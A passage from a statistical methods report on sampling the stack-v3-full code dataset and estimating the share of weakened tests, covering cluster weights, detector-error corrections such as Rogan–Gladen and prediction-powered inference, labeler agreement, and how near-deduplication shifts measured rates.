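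Real repositories also differ in size, and many have fewer than 20 test cases. When the number of labeled cases varies a lot between clusters, Kalton and colleagues replace $m$ with an average that gives large clusters more weight, the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. For clusters of 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40, the ordinary average is 20 and the weighted one is 26. Labeling every test case in each chosen repository is therefore inefficient, because the largest repositories raise the weighted average. The projects that Wang and colleagues studied had between 1 and 5,121 test cases, and the largest held 5.3% of the total.

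### Four ways to draw the sample

Drawing test files at random and labeling every test case in them gives all test cases the same chance of selection. Two files will rarely come from the same repository, so test cases are strongly clustered only within files. But a detector that follows imports needs the surrounding repository, so each new file usually requires preparing another repository.

Drawing repositories at random makes better use of that preparation, although most of the repositories drawn will have no tests. If 17% of repositories have tests, finding 723 that do takes about 4,250 draws. Labeling 20 test cases in each of those 723 also makes a test case in a small project far more likely to be selected than one in a large project.

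Survey statisticians usually avoid this by giving larger clusters a larger chance of selection. If a repository's chance is proportional to its number of test cases, and the study labels the same number of test cases in each chosen repository, every test case has the same chance of being labeled. Nobody knows the number of test cases in advance, but the number of files with test-like names is a reasonable substitute, with a weight to correct for its errors.

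Stratified sampling divides the repositories into groups, called strata, and samples each separately. Language, stars and age are sensible ways to group them, because skip markers and assertion libraries differ by language, stars indicate how many people may be watching a project, and older projects may use older test frameworks. *On the Creation of Representative Samples of Software Repositories* (Gorostidi, Ait et al., 2024) recommends sampling each group in proportion to its size, which gives every repository the same chance of selection. Taking extra repositories from small groups allows better comparisons between groups, but the study then needs weights to estimate overall rates.

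A weight is the inverse of the probability of selection, so it gives the number of test cases in the corpus that one labeled test case represents. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect an estimated rate:

| Design | Relative weight of each labeled test case |
|---|---|
| Test files at random, all test cases labeled | Equal |
| Repositories at random, $m$ test cases from each | $M_i / m$ |
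| Repositories in proportion to test cases, $m$ from each | Equal |
| Repositories in proportion to test files, $m$ test cases from each | $M_i / (x_i m)$ |
| Repositories at random within strata, $m$ test cases from each | $(N_h / n_h) \times (M_i / m)$ |

Here $M_i$ is the number of test cases in repository $i$ and $x_i$ its number of test files. Stratum $h$ contains $N_h$ repositories, of which the study draws $n_h$. If a repository has fewer than $m$ test cases, the study labels all of them and uses that number in place of $m$. The estimated rate is then

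$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_j w_j y_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of labeled test case $j$ and $y_j$ is 1 if it is weakened and 0 if not.

Leaving out the weights can badly bias the estimate. Suppose a corpus has 900 small repositories with 10 test cases each, 5% of them weakened, and 100 large ones with 500 each, 1% of them weakened. Then 950 of the 59,000 test cases are weakened, or 1.6%. A study that draws repositories at random and labels 10 test cases in each will get an average estimate of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 1% = 4.6%, nearly three times too high. A larger sample would not remove this bias. Giving each test case from a large repository a weight of 50 brings the estimate back to 1.6%.

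The error can also go the other way. *Deja Vu at Scale* (2026) examines repeated steps in Gherkin, a language for writing tests as plain sentences. Across 347 repositories, 80.2% of all steps were duplicates, but the median repository's rate was 58.6%, because very large repositories dominated the overall figure and tended to have higher duplication rates.

Díaz, Pérez and Gil-Borrás (2026), in *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering*, provide a full example of strata and weights. They searched repositories that coding agents had worked on for files that organize such work, such as written rules for the agent. They took all 2,807 of the most popular repositories and 1,000 from each of three other groups:

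| Stars | Repositories | Drawn | Weight | Share with at least one such file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 | 2,807 | 2,807 | 1.00 | 65.3% |
| 10 or more, outside the top group | 3,665 | 1,000 | 3.67 | 46.4% |
| 1 to 9 | 15,941 | 1,000 | 15.94 | 33.7% |
| 0 | 93,798 | 1,000 | 93.80 | 17.4% |

The weighted estimate for the whole population is 21.7%. Without weights, the estimate from the successfully cloned repositories would be about 49%. Stratifying was still worthwhile because a simple random sample of 3,000 would have included only about 95 repositories with 10 or more stars.

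Such unequal weights make estimates for the whole population less precise. Kalton and colleagues give the design effect from weights as 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean), assuming that the groups have similar averages and variances. The design effect is about 3.9 for the sample design of Díaz and colleagues, so their 5,807 repositories give roughly the same precision as 1,490 drawn with equal probability.

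A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish multiplies this factor by the one for clustering. *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri, 1999) shows that the product can serve as a conservative value for planning. With factors of 3.9 for weights and 4.8 for clustering, the study of a 2% rate would need about 56,000 labels. A study should oversample popular projects much less heavily than this unless its main purpose is to compare them with obscure ones.

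### The first files and the most-starred projects

The easiest sample to obtain is the beginning of the dataset. Large datasets are divided into many files, called shards, and one of Hugging Face's code examples for version 3 reads only the first metadata shard. That shard is fine for learning what the columns contain but risky as a sample, because its repositories may have something in common, such as being created or crawled around the same time. Hugging Face does not state in its documentation that the order is random. The ten repositories in the training set's preview are not sorted by name or number, but they are weak evidence about the order of the other 224 million.

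According to BigCode's *the-stack-dedup*, version 1 lists a file that appears in several repositories only under the first in alphabetical order. Repositories whose names come early in the alphabet therefore keep more of their shared files, which would also bias a sample of repositories.

Sorting repositories by a hash of their ID removes any such order. Díaz and colleagues combined each ID with a fixed piece of text, hashed the result, sorted the repositories by hash and took the first 1,000 in each group. Anyone with the same list and text can reproduce the sample.

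The other shortcut, taking only the projects with the most stars, can bias the estimate. In the example above, a study of only the most popular repositories would have reported 65.3% instead of 21.7%. For weakened tests, the error could go in either direction. Wang and colleagues avoided taking only the top projects because projects of different sizes may organize their tests very differently. The review *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (Baltes and Ralph, 2020) found that random sampling of any kind is rare in the field.

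### A plan for stack-v3-full

`stack-v3-full` has two parts. The metadata part has one row per repository, with its stars, forks, creation date and a list of all its files. The contents part has one row per unique file, with the file's text, and is divided by language. An identifier computed from the text, `content_id`, links the two parts. A study can therefore use the metadata as its sampling frame, the list from which it draws its sample, without downloading all 113.7 TB of code.

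The sampling frame has gaps. The crawler took forks (copies of other repositories) only if they had at least five stars, and Hugging Face excluded files with restrictive licenses. Hugging Face also removes repositories at their owners' request before each new release, so researchers should record which release they used.

The first step is to count test files in the metadata. This query, for the database program DuckDB, does so for Python:

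```sql
CREATE TABLE frame AS
WITH entries AS (
  SELECT repo_id,
         github_metadata.stars AS stars,
         github_metadata.repo_created_at AS created,
         UNNEST(files) AS f
  FROM 'metadata/*.parquet'
)
SELECT repo_id, stars, created, count(*) AS test_files
FROM entries
WHERE f.language = 'Python'
  AND f.content_id IS NOT NULL
  AND regexp_matches(f.file_path, '(^|/)(test_[^/]*|[^/]*_test)\.py$')
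GROUP BY ALL;
```

`UNNEST` turns each repository's list of files into separate rows, and the last condition keeps only files whose names match pytest's defaults. Java and JavaScript need the same query with their own file name patterns. A repository with tests in two languages then appears in two sampling frames, which is harmless if the study samples each language separately.

Next, the study divides each language's repositories by stars and creation date, for example into those with 0, 1 to 9, 10 to 100 and more than 100 stars, created before or after 2022. Repositories with no test-like file names need their own stratum, because some will have tests in unexpected places. This group is so large that one weakened test found in it may represent an enormous number of others and swing the total, so it is safer to also report the group separately.

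Within each of the other strata, the study draws repositories in proportion to their test files:

```python
from hashlib import md5

def is_chosen(repo_id, test_files, total, wanted, seed="tests-v1"):
    u = int(md5(f"{repo_id}-{seed}".encode()).hexdigest(), 16) / 2**128
    return u < min(1, wanted * test_files / total)
```

`total` is the number of test files in the stratum, and `wanted` is the approximate number of repositories to draw. The hash gives each repository a fixed number `u` between 0 and 1, and the function picks the repository if `u` is below its selection probability.

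Suppose a stratum has 10 million test files and the target sample is 500 repositories. A repository with 20 test files has a selection probability of 500 × 20 / 10,000,000, or 0.001. If it has 200 test cases and the study labels 20 of them, each labeled case has a weight of 1/0.001 × 200/20 = 10,000. A repository with 2 test files and 20 test cases has a selection probability of 0.0001, and the study labels all 20 cases, so each also has a weight of 10,000. Weights differ when repositories have different numbers of test cases per file, when a repository has fewer than 20 test cases, or when the function caps a probability at 1. For example, a repository with 1 test file and 10 test cases has a selection probability of 0.00005, so each of its test cases has a weight of 20,000.

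The study then has to rebuild each chosen repository, because a detector needs more than the test file. It may need the module that defines a skip marker, the helpers that contain assertions, the code under test, and settings files such as `pytest.ini`. With the IDs of the chosen repositories in a table called `chosen`, a second query collects all of these:

```sql
CREATE TABLE context AS
WITH entries AS (
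  SELECT repo_id, UNNEST(files) AS f
  FROM 'metadata/*.parquet'
  WHERE repo_id IN (SELECT repo_id FROM chosen)
)
SELECT e.repo_id, e.f.file_path, c.content
FROM entries AS e
JOIN 'contents/*/*.parquet' AS c
  ON e.f.content_id = c.content_id;
```

The query searches every language because a Python project keeps some settings in other formats, such as TOML or YAML. Running the query once for the whole sample is best, since the contents are not grouped by repository and each run may have to search all of them. Writing each text to its original path, in a separate folder for each repository, lets the detector follow imports.

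Two repositories can contain exactly the same test file, but the contents part stores its text only once. The query returns the file for both repositories, and the detector should check it in each, because identical text can need different labels. For example, the file may import a marker called `minversion` that skips the test in one project and does nothing in the other. A study that starts from the contents part and picks one repository for each file counts each duplicated file only once, which can affect the rate even if the researchers didn't intend to remove duplicates.

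Some files will be missing, because many entries in the metadata have no stored text. If the repository still exists, the file's path and the recorded version of the repository can be used to look for it on GitHub. When Díaz and colleagues tried in August 2026 to copy repositories from a dataset that ended in July 2025, 14.4% of the repositories without stars had been deleted or made private. If the label depends on a missing file, the label is "cannot tell".

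Once the files are in place, the detector lists every test case in the repository. The number of test cases is $M_i$, which is used in the weights. A second hash, of the file path and test name, can pick the 20 cases to label. People then check a selection of flagged and unflagged cases to measure the detector's errors.

Unlike the training set, `stack-v3-full` has not been stripped of personal data, so it may contain email addresses, passwords and working access keys. Hugging Face makes users responsible for removing these from anything they derive from the dataset. Researchers should remove them before sending code to an outside language model or showing it to hired labelers. Test files are likely to contain such data because developers sometimes paste real credentials into them. Researchers can publish their labels without the code, as Díaz and colleagues did, by giving the repository,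 path, version and a hash of each file.

The margin of error has to account for the clustering. One way is to resample whole repositories, as Russo did. Within each stratum, a program draws repositories at random with replacement and keeps all the labeled test cases in each, then recalculates the weighted rate. It does this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval.

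This method fails if the sample contains no weakened tests, because every repetition then gives zero. Díaz and colleagues used the Wilson interval, which works for proportions near zero. It can also be used for a clustered sample if the number of test cases is divided by the design effect. If a study found no instances of a pattern among 14,458 equally weighted test cases, the upper limit would be 0.03% if they were treated as independent and 0.13% with a design effect of 4.8.

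## Correcting the count for detector errors

The share of test cases that a detector flags can differ from the share that are weakened, because the detector misses some weakened tests and flags some clean ones by mistake.

### Small false-positive rates and rare patterns

The Python data put empty tests at 0.12% of test cases or somewhat more, so suppose that 100,000 test cases include 120 empty ones. A detector with 90% sensitivity finds 108 of them. If its specificity is 99.5%, it also flags 0.5% of the other 99,880, or about 499. The total is 607 flags, or 0.61% of test cases, about five times the true rate.

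The detector can miss at most the 120 real cases, but it can wrongly flag any of the nearly 100,000 clean ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at the image-sharing site Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of posts. If 0.1% of what users see violates a policy, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. Pinterest therefore tunes the model's instructions mainly to reduce false positives, while keeping sensitivity above a minimum.

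### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Anyone who knows a detector's sensitivity and specificity can work backward from the observed rate to the true one. Let $\theta$ be the true rate, $p$ the observed rate, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity. Flags come either from weakened tests or from clean ones, so

$$p = Se\,\theta + (1 - Sp)(1 - \theta)$$

Collecting the terms in $\theta$ gives $p = (Se + Sp - 1)\,\theta + (1 - Sp)$, and therefore

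$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator is the observed rate minus the false-positive rate. The denominator, known as Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags weakened and clean tests equally often. In the second case, the flags provide no information about the true rate, and the formula is undefined.

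With an observed rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 90%, the result depends almost entirely on the specificity:

| Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.2% |
| 99.5% | 1.7% |
| 99% | 1.1% |
| 98% | 0% |
| 97% | −1.1% |

Sensitivity has much less influence. At 99.5% specificity, lowering it from 90% to 80% only raises the corrected rate from 1.7% to 1.9%.

The negative rate in the last row is impossible. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that such a result means the observed rate could not have come from a detector with that sensitivity and specificity. A detector that flags 2% of all test cases cannot be flagging 3% of the clean ones unless it flags less than 2% of the weakened ones. So either the specificity figure is wrong for this corpus or chance has distorted one of the inputs. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos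 (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, say that negative results are common in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measures how often language models recommend items missing from a catalog. One of its specificity figures rested on three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with that figure were negative.

Dobi and colleagues apply the correction only when the false-positive rate is at least about a tenth of the measured rate. For a measured rate of 2%, that means a specificity of 99.8% or lower.

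### How little a small validation set proves

Sensitivity and specificity come from a validation set, a collection of cases that people have labeled by hand. PyNose, the smell detector for Python, found all three test suites with an ignored test in its validation set, which gives a sensitivity of 100%. But a much worse detector could have done the same. If its true sensitivity were 29%, it would find three out of three with a probability of 0.29³, or about 2.5%, which is the cutoff for the lower end of an exact 95% confidence interval. In general, the lower limit after finding all $n$ cases is $0.025^{1/n}$:

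| Smell | Suites found | Lower 95% limit for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown Test (no assertion) | 10 of 10 | 69% |
| Ignored Test | 3 of 3 | 29% |
| Redundant Assertion | 2 of 2 | 16% |
| Empty Test | 1 of 1 | 2.5% |

Even these limits are generous, because they treat the suites as independent although all of them came from eight projects.

The evidence on specificity is also limited. PyNose raised no false alarms for ignored tests in the other 70 suites, but that result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 5.1%. If PyNose flagged 2% of the suites in a corpus, every flag could therefore be wrong. Establishing a specificity of at least 99.5% requires 736 clean cases with no false positives, and 99.9% requires about 3,700.

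The standard formula for the variance of the corrected rate shows where the uncertainty comes from:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{r}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of test cases the detector labeled, and the validation set has $m$ weakened and $r$ clean test cases. When the pattern is rare, $\theta^2$ is tiny, so the sensitivity term is close to zero and the specificity term is the largest. With 100,000 detector-labeled cases, 100 weakened and 1,000 clean validation cases, and a specificity of 99.5%, the corrected rate in the example is 1.7% ± 0.5 percentage points.

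In a real example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. About 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

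*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* points out that Rogan and Gladen's confidence interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use an improved version that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each validation count, so three out of three becomes four out of five. They also derive a rule for dividing the labels between clean and weakened validation cases, which gives about 11 clean cases for every weakened one in the example above.

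Clustering widens the interval further. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a language model to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, handled clustering and detector error together. It resampled whole papers 10,000 times, as a corpus study would resample repositories. For each resample, it also drew a new sensitivity and specificity from the range consistent with the validation data and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula.

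### Labeling flagged and unflagged cases

A more direct design does without sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the flagged cases and another of the unflagged ones, and the study weights each result by the size of its group. Suppose a detector flags 2,000 of 100,000 test cases:

| Group | Test cases | Checked by hand | Weakened | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 400 | 340 (85%) | 1,700 |
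| Unflagged | 98,000 | 1,000 | 5 (0.5%) | 490 |
| **Both** | **100,000** | **1,400** | | **2,190 (2.19%)** |

The usual 95% margin of error is 0.43 points, and 97% of the variance comes from the unflagged group. Each unflagged case that people check represents 98 test cases, so one more miss would raise the estimate by about 0.1 points, whereas one more correct flag would raise it by 0.005 points. With only five misses, the exact interval is more reliable than the usual approximation. It ranges from about 160 to 1,140 missed tests, which would put the total between 1.9% and 2.8% even if the 85% were exactly right.

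The detector is still worth having, because a purely random sample would need about 4,400 labeled test cases instead of 1,400 to get the same margin. Labeling fewer flagged cases and more unflagged ones would help little, since the best split of the 1,400 (about 130 flagged and 1,270 unflagged) only reduces the margin to 0.40 points.

Dividing the unflagged group again can reduce the margin further. Suppose a looser rule picks out 4,000 suspicious cases that contain 400 of the 490 missed tests, leaving 90 among the other 94,000. Labeling 500 cases from each part would reduce the margin to about 0.28 points on average. Pinterest does something similar. It samples posts with high risk scores more often, then gives each one less weight in the estimate, and this has made violations 6 to 11 times as common in its samples.

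A sample of 500 from the 94,000 will contain none of the 90 weakened tests about 62% of the time. The estimate will then be slightly too low, and the calculated margin of error will be much too small because that part will appear to have no variance. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, may have encountered the same problem with 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. When a model's predictions guided which transactions to label, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 63% to 82% of the time at the smallest labeling budget. Methods that chose transactions uniformly reached 92%. Wu and colleagues suspect the cause was the 39 frauds to which the model gave a probability below 1%, since a sample that misses them makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Weakened tests that a detector misses because their skip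 marker has an unexpected name could have the same effect.

The checked shares also do not carry over to a different corpus. The detector in the table has an estimated sensitivity of 77.6% and specificity of 99.7%. In a corpus where weakened tests were a tenth as common, at 0.22%, only 36% of its flags would be right instead of 85%. Reusing the shares of 85% and 0.5% would give an estimate of 0.90%, about four times the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction would recover the 0.22% if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. Lee and colleagues recommend it for this reason when the validation set and the target data may have different true rates. The correction loses this advantage if people can label a random sample of the target corpus itself.

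### Prediction-powered inference

Often the hand-labeled cases are a plain random sample, drawn without regard to the flags. Prediction-powered inference combines such a sample with machine labels for a much larger one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the machine's rate in the large sample and subtract its average error in the small one:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_j) - Y_j\bigr)$$

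Here $f$ is 1 if the detector flags a test case and 0 if not, and $Y_j$ is the human label. The large sample has $N$ cases and the hand-labeled one has $n$. The 95% interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the detector's errors and $\hat\sigma^2_f$ the variance of its labels.

Suppose people label 1,400 random test cases and find 25 weakened, while the detector flags 21 of the 1,400, 18 of them correctly. The human labels alone give an estimate of 1.8%, plus or minus 0.7 points. The detector flagged 2% of a larger sample of 100,000, but its count in the labeled sample was 4 cases too low, or 0.29% of that sample. Adding that to the 2% gives a combined estimate of 2.3%, and the margin falls to 0.45 points. Part of the correction arises because the labeled sample happened to have a lower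 share of flagged cases than the large sample, 1.5% instead of 2%.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists three assumptions that the method makes, none of them about how good the detector is. First, the hand-labeled cases must come from the same population as the rest, so a study cannot label only the repositories that were easy to rebuild. Second, the detector must have all its inputs for every case, including any imported file it needs. Third, the labels must be ones that nobody used to build the detector. Song and colleagues found that reusing training data made the intervals too narrow. A researcher who uses the 1,400 labels to fix the detector's rules therefore needs a fresh labeled sample to compute the estimate.

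A valid interval can still be wide. When the detector labels a very large sample, the method gives a narrower interval than the human labels alone only if the detector's errors vary less than the true labels do. For a rare pattern, this roughly means that the detector must mislabel a smaller share of test cases than the share that are weakened. The empty-test detector from the start of this section mislabels about 0.5% of cases, but the pattern's rate is only 0.12%, so using the detector would make the interval about twice as wide as using the human labels alone.

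A later version, PPI++, avoids this by scaling the machine's contribution:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{large}} - \hat p_{\text{small}})$$

$\bar Y$ is the human rate, and the bracket contains the difference between the detector's flag rates in the large and small samples. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the detector. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that for yes-or-no labels and a very large machine-labeled sample, the best $\lambda$ is the share of flagged cases whose true label is yes, minus the same share among unflagged cases. In the example, this is 18/21 − 7/1,379, or 0.85, which gives an estimate of 2.2%. Weighting the two groups as in the table above gives the same figure. The two methods are nearly the same calculation, so the choice between them depends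 mostly on whether people label cases at random or within each group.

Chen and colleagues also prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, unless the detector is perfect. They tested the methods on people's choices between two chatbots' answers, using language models as judges and human labels for 10% of the data. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide on average with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. The judges were poor, with $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46, so the gap should be much smaller for a good detector of skip markers.

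*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses labels from three inexpensive language models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, to estimate the share of misinformation in a set of headlines. Its method needed 616 human labels for an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with 742 for the best alternative. But 55% of those headlines were misinformation, so the reduction may not hold for a rate near 2%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software that calculates sample sizes for planning a study.

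Asking a model the same question several times does not replace human labels. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports simulations in which a statistical model fitted only to repeated machine judgments overestimated the rate by 21 to 30 points. Repetition exposes inconsistent answers but not errors the model makes every time, such as classifying a smoke test as a weakened one.

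### Accuracy that differs by language or framework

A single sensitivity and specificity for a whole corpus can hide large differences. A detector that does not recognize AssertJ will wrongly flag many Java tests as having no assertion and make no such mistake in Python. Here is a hypothetical corpus with equal numbers of Python and Java test cases and a sensitivity of 90% in both:

| Language | True rate | Specificity | Flagged | Corrected with the overall specificity of 99% |
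|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 2.0% | 99.5% | 2.29% | 1.45% |
| Java | 1.5% | 98.5% | 2.83% | 2.05% |
| Both | 1.75% | 99.0% | 2.56% | 1.75% |

The overall rate is right, but the languages are in the wrong order. More data would make the wrong order look more certain.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. He compared two language models' accuracy on exam questions, using a third model as the judge and one set of validation labels for both. In biology, one of the judges, Mistral Large, had a $J$ of 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. In the worst case, the correction gave a negative difference with high confidence when the true difference was positive. Fiedler shows that the bias grows in proportion to $1/J$, so sharing labels is most dangerous when the detector is weak. He advises estimating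 $J$ separately for each group before trusting a comparison, and warns that finding no clear difference between the estimates does not prove that there is none.

A study that compares languages therefore needs validation labels from each language, and preferably from each major framework. Each pattern also needs its own labels, so the amount of labeling grows quickly. If the study estimates only an overall rate, a random sample of the whole corpus is enough. The validation cases should then be drawn at random from the main sample and keep their weights. Otherwise, if the detector does worse on large repositories and test cases from those repositories have large weights, the validation set will understate the errors that affect the estimate most.

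### Labelers who disagree

All these methods treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues say so in a footnote, which assumes that people agree or settle disagreements by a fixed rule. In the PyNose study, three researchers labeled the tests separately and then discussed them until they agreed. Pinterest compares its model with the majority vote of three people, and reports that such a majority differs measurably from a single reviewer.

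Simple percentages make labelers look more consistent than they are when a pattern is rare. Suppose two people each mark 2% of test cases as weakened and agree on 98% of all cases. They then both mark 1% of the cases, and each marks another 1% that the other does not, so they agree on only a third of the cases that either marked. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

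$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Here $p_e$ is 0.02² + 0.98², or 96.08%, so kappa is 0.49, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Labelers can also wrongly mark clean tests as weakened, and these errors matter most among unflagged cases. If they do this for 0.5% of clean tests, about five of 1,000 unflagged cases will look like misses even if the detector missed nothing. In the earlier example, those five cases add 0.49 points to an estimate of 2.19%. Two more people can check all five in a few minutes. They should also recheck a random selection of the cases marked clean, because rechecking only the positives can lower the estimate but not raise it. The labeling form should hide the detector's result. The form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed it, and the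 paper acknowledges that this pulls people's labels toward the machine's.

Discussion can resolve disagreements caused by carelessness or a vague rule, but not the codebook's "cannot tell" cases, such as a bare `> 0`. A majority vote on those cases would only produce a label based on three guesses. The study can instead report the rate both with all of them left out of the count and with all of them included.

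Suppose that 35 of the 60 flagged cases not counted as weakened and 20 of the 1,000 unflagged cases should have been labeled "cannot tell". The lower figure counts none of these as weakened and stays at 2.19%. The upper figure counts all of them and is 0.02 × 375/400 + 0.98 × 25/1,000, or 4.3%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the 20 unflagged cases.

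## How deduplication, license rules and snapshots change the rate

A measured rate applies only to the collection of files that was sampled, and The Stack includes several collections made from the same code. The Stack removes copies, leaves out files with certain licenses, and saves each repository as it stood at one moment. Each step can change the share of weakened tests without changing any test.

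### How near-deduplication works

Identical files are common, and they are easy to find because they have the same hash. For version 1 of The Stack, Kocetkov and colleagues downloaded repositories containing 51.76 billion files, but only 5.28 billion of these were unique.

Near-copies, which differ by a few words, take more work. Hugging Face describes a procedure for version 3 that amounts to this:

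1. Split each file into tokens (here roughly words and numbers) and list every run of five consecutive tokens.
2. Apply 256 different hash functions to the list and record the smallest value that each one produces. These 256 numbers are the file's MinHash signature.
3. Use the signatures to find pairs of files that may be similar, and estimate how similar they are.
4. Link the pairs with a similarity of at least 0.7, and treat all files connected by such links as one cluster.
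5. For the training set, keep one file per cluster, from the repository with the most stars. Break ties by the number of forks, then in favor of a permissive license, then in favor of the oldest repository.

The measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of runs that two files share divided by the number that occur in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

For any one hash function, the two files have the same smallest value with probability $J$. The share of the 256 values that match therefore estimates $J$, with a standard error of about 0.03 when the true similarity is 0.7.

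Billions of signatures are too many to compare pair by pair. The usual shortcut, which *Near-duplicate Detection with Locality-Sensitive Hashing and Datasketch* explains, is to split each signature into bands of a few numbers and compare only files that match on every number in at least one band. With 32 bands of eight numbers, for example, two files with a similarity of 0.95 would almost certainly be compared. The chance would be about 85% at a similarity of 0.7, so the method misses some near-copies, and about 12% at 0.5.

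Linking pairs into clusters can group files that have little in common. If file A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up together, even if A and C are very different. LLM360's *Why legacy bucket unionization breaks LSH MinHash dedup* criticizes a related method that merges overlapping groups of candidates and keeps one file from each merged group. In version 3, Hugging Face checks the estimated similarity of every pair, which removes false matches, but a chain of true matches can still connect two quite different files. Test files that hundreds of students adapted from the same exercise could easily form such a chain, and the training set would keep only one of them.

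### One added skip marker

Suppose a test file has $n$ tokens, and someone copies it and adds `@pytest.mark.skip` above a test in the middle. If the program splits code at punctuation, the marker adds three tokens. It breaks four of the old five-token runs and creates seven new ones. Assuming that no run occurs twice, the similarity between the original and the copy is

$$J = \frac{n-8}{n+3}$$

For a file of 200 tokens, the similarity is 0.95, so the two files almost certainly belong to the same cluster. The similarity reaches 0.7 at 34 tokens, and most test files are longer than that. The one-test file for `total_with_tax` has only 16 tokens, so a skipped copy of it would count as a different file.

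Deduplication keeps only one file from each cluster of near-duplicates, and the choice doesn't depend on what the files contain. If one copy of a test has a skip marker and the other doesn't, deduplication keeps whichever copy is in the more popular repository.

Ties in stars and forks must be frequent, because many repositories have neither. In version 2, Lozhkov and colleagues broke ties by keeping the file with the latest commit date. Version 3 gives priority to files with a permissive license, then to files from the oldest repository. A copy is usually in a newer repository than the original, so version 3 will tend to keep the original. Version 2 may more often have kept the copy, along with any skip marker that the copier added.

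### From 10.9% to 1.0%

A hypothetical corpus has 10,000 test files, of which 1,000 are copies of one file with a skipped test. Another 90 files also have skipped tests, and no other files are near-copies of each other. Before deduplication, 1,090 files (10.9%) have a skipped test. Deduplication removes 999 of the copies, which leaves 91 of 9,001 files (1.0%) with a skipped test.

The deduplication method probably affects how many tests from templates remain in a corpus. Android Studio, Google's programming environment for phone apps, has long put a sample test in new projects that asserts that 2 + 2 equals 4, which the codebook counts as an always-true assertion. The copies usually name different packages in their first line, so removing exact duplicates would leave them in place, while near-deduplication would merge many of them.

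Deduplication changes the rate in two ways, by giving every cluster the same weight and by selecting which file represents it. Let cluster $k$ have $n_k$ files, a share $f_k$ of which contain a skip, and let $s_k$ be 1 if the surviving file contains one and 0 if not. With $K$ clusters, counting a file without near-copies as a cluster of one, three rates are possible:

$$p_{\text{files}} = \frac{\sum_k n_k f_k}{\sum_k n_k} \qquad p_{\text{clusters}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k f_k \qquad p_{\text{kept}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k s_k$$

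The difference between $p_{\text{files}}$ and $p_{\text{clusters}}$ comes from removing copies, and the difference between $p_{\text{clusters}}$ and $p_{\text{kept}}$ comes from choosing the most popular copy. That choice makes no difference in the example above, because all 1,000 copies have the skip, but it can matter a lot elsewhere. Suppose there are 2,000 clusters of five files, and one file in each cluster has a skip. $p_{\text{files}}$ and $p_{\text{clusters}}$ are both 20%, but $p_{\text{kept}}$ is 0% if the file with the skip is never the most popular one and 100% if it always is.

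The right figure depends on the claim. The 10.9% describes public code as someone browsing repositories would find it, and the training data of a model whose developers did not remove duplicates. The 1.0% applies to models trained on a corpus with near-duplicates removed, such as version 3's training set. Some models fall in between because their developers removed only exact duplicates. Kocetkov and colleagues report this for several earlier code models, including AlphaCode and PolyCoder.

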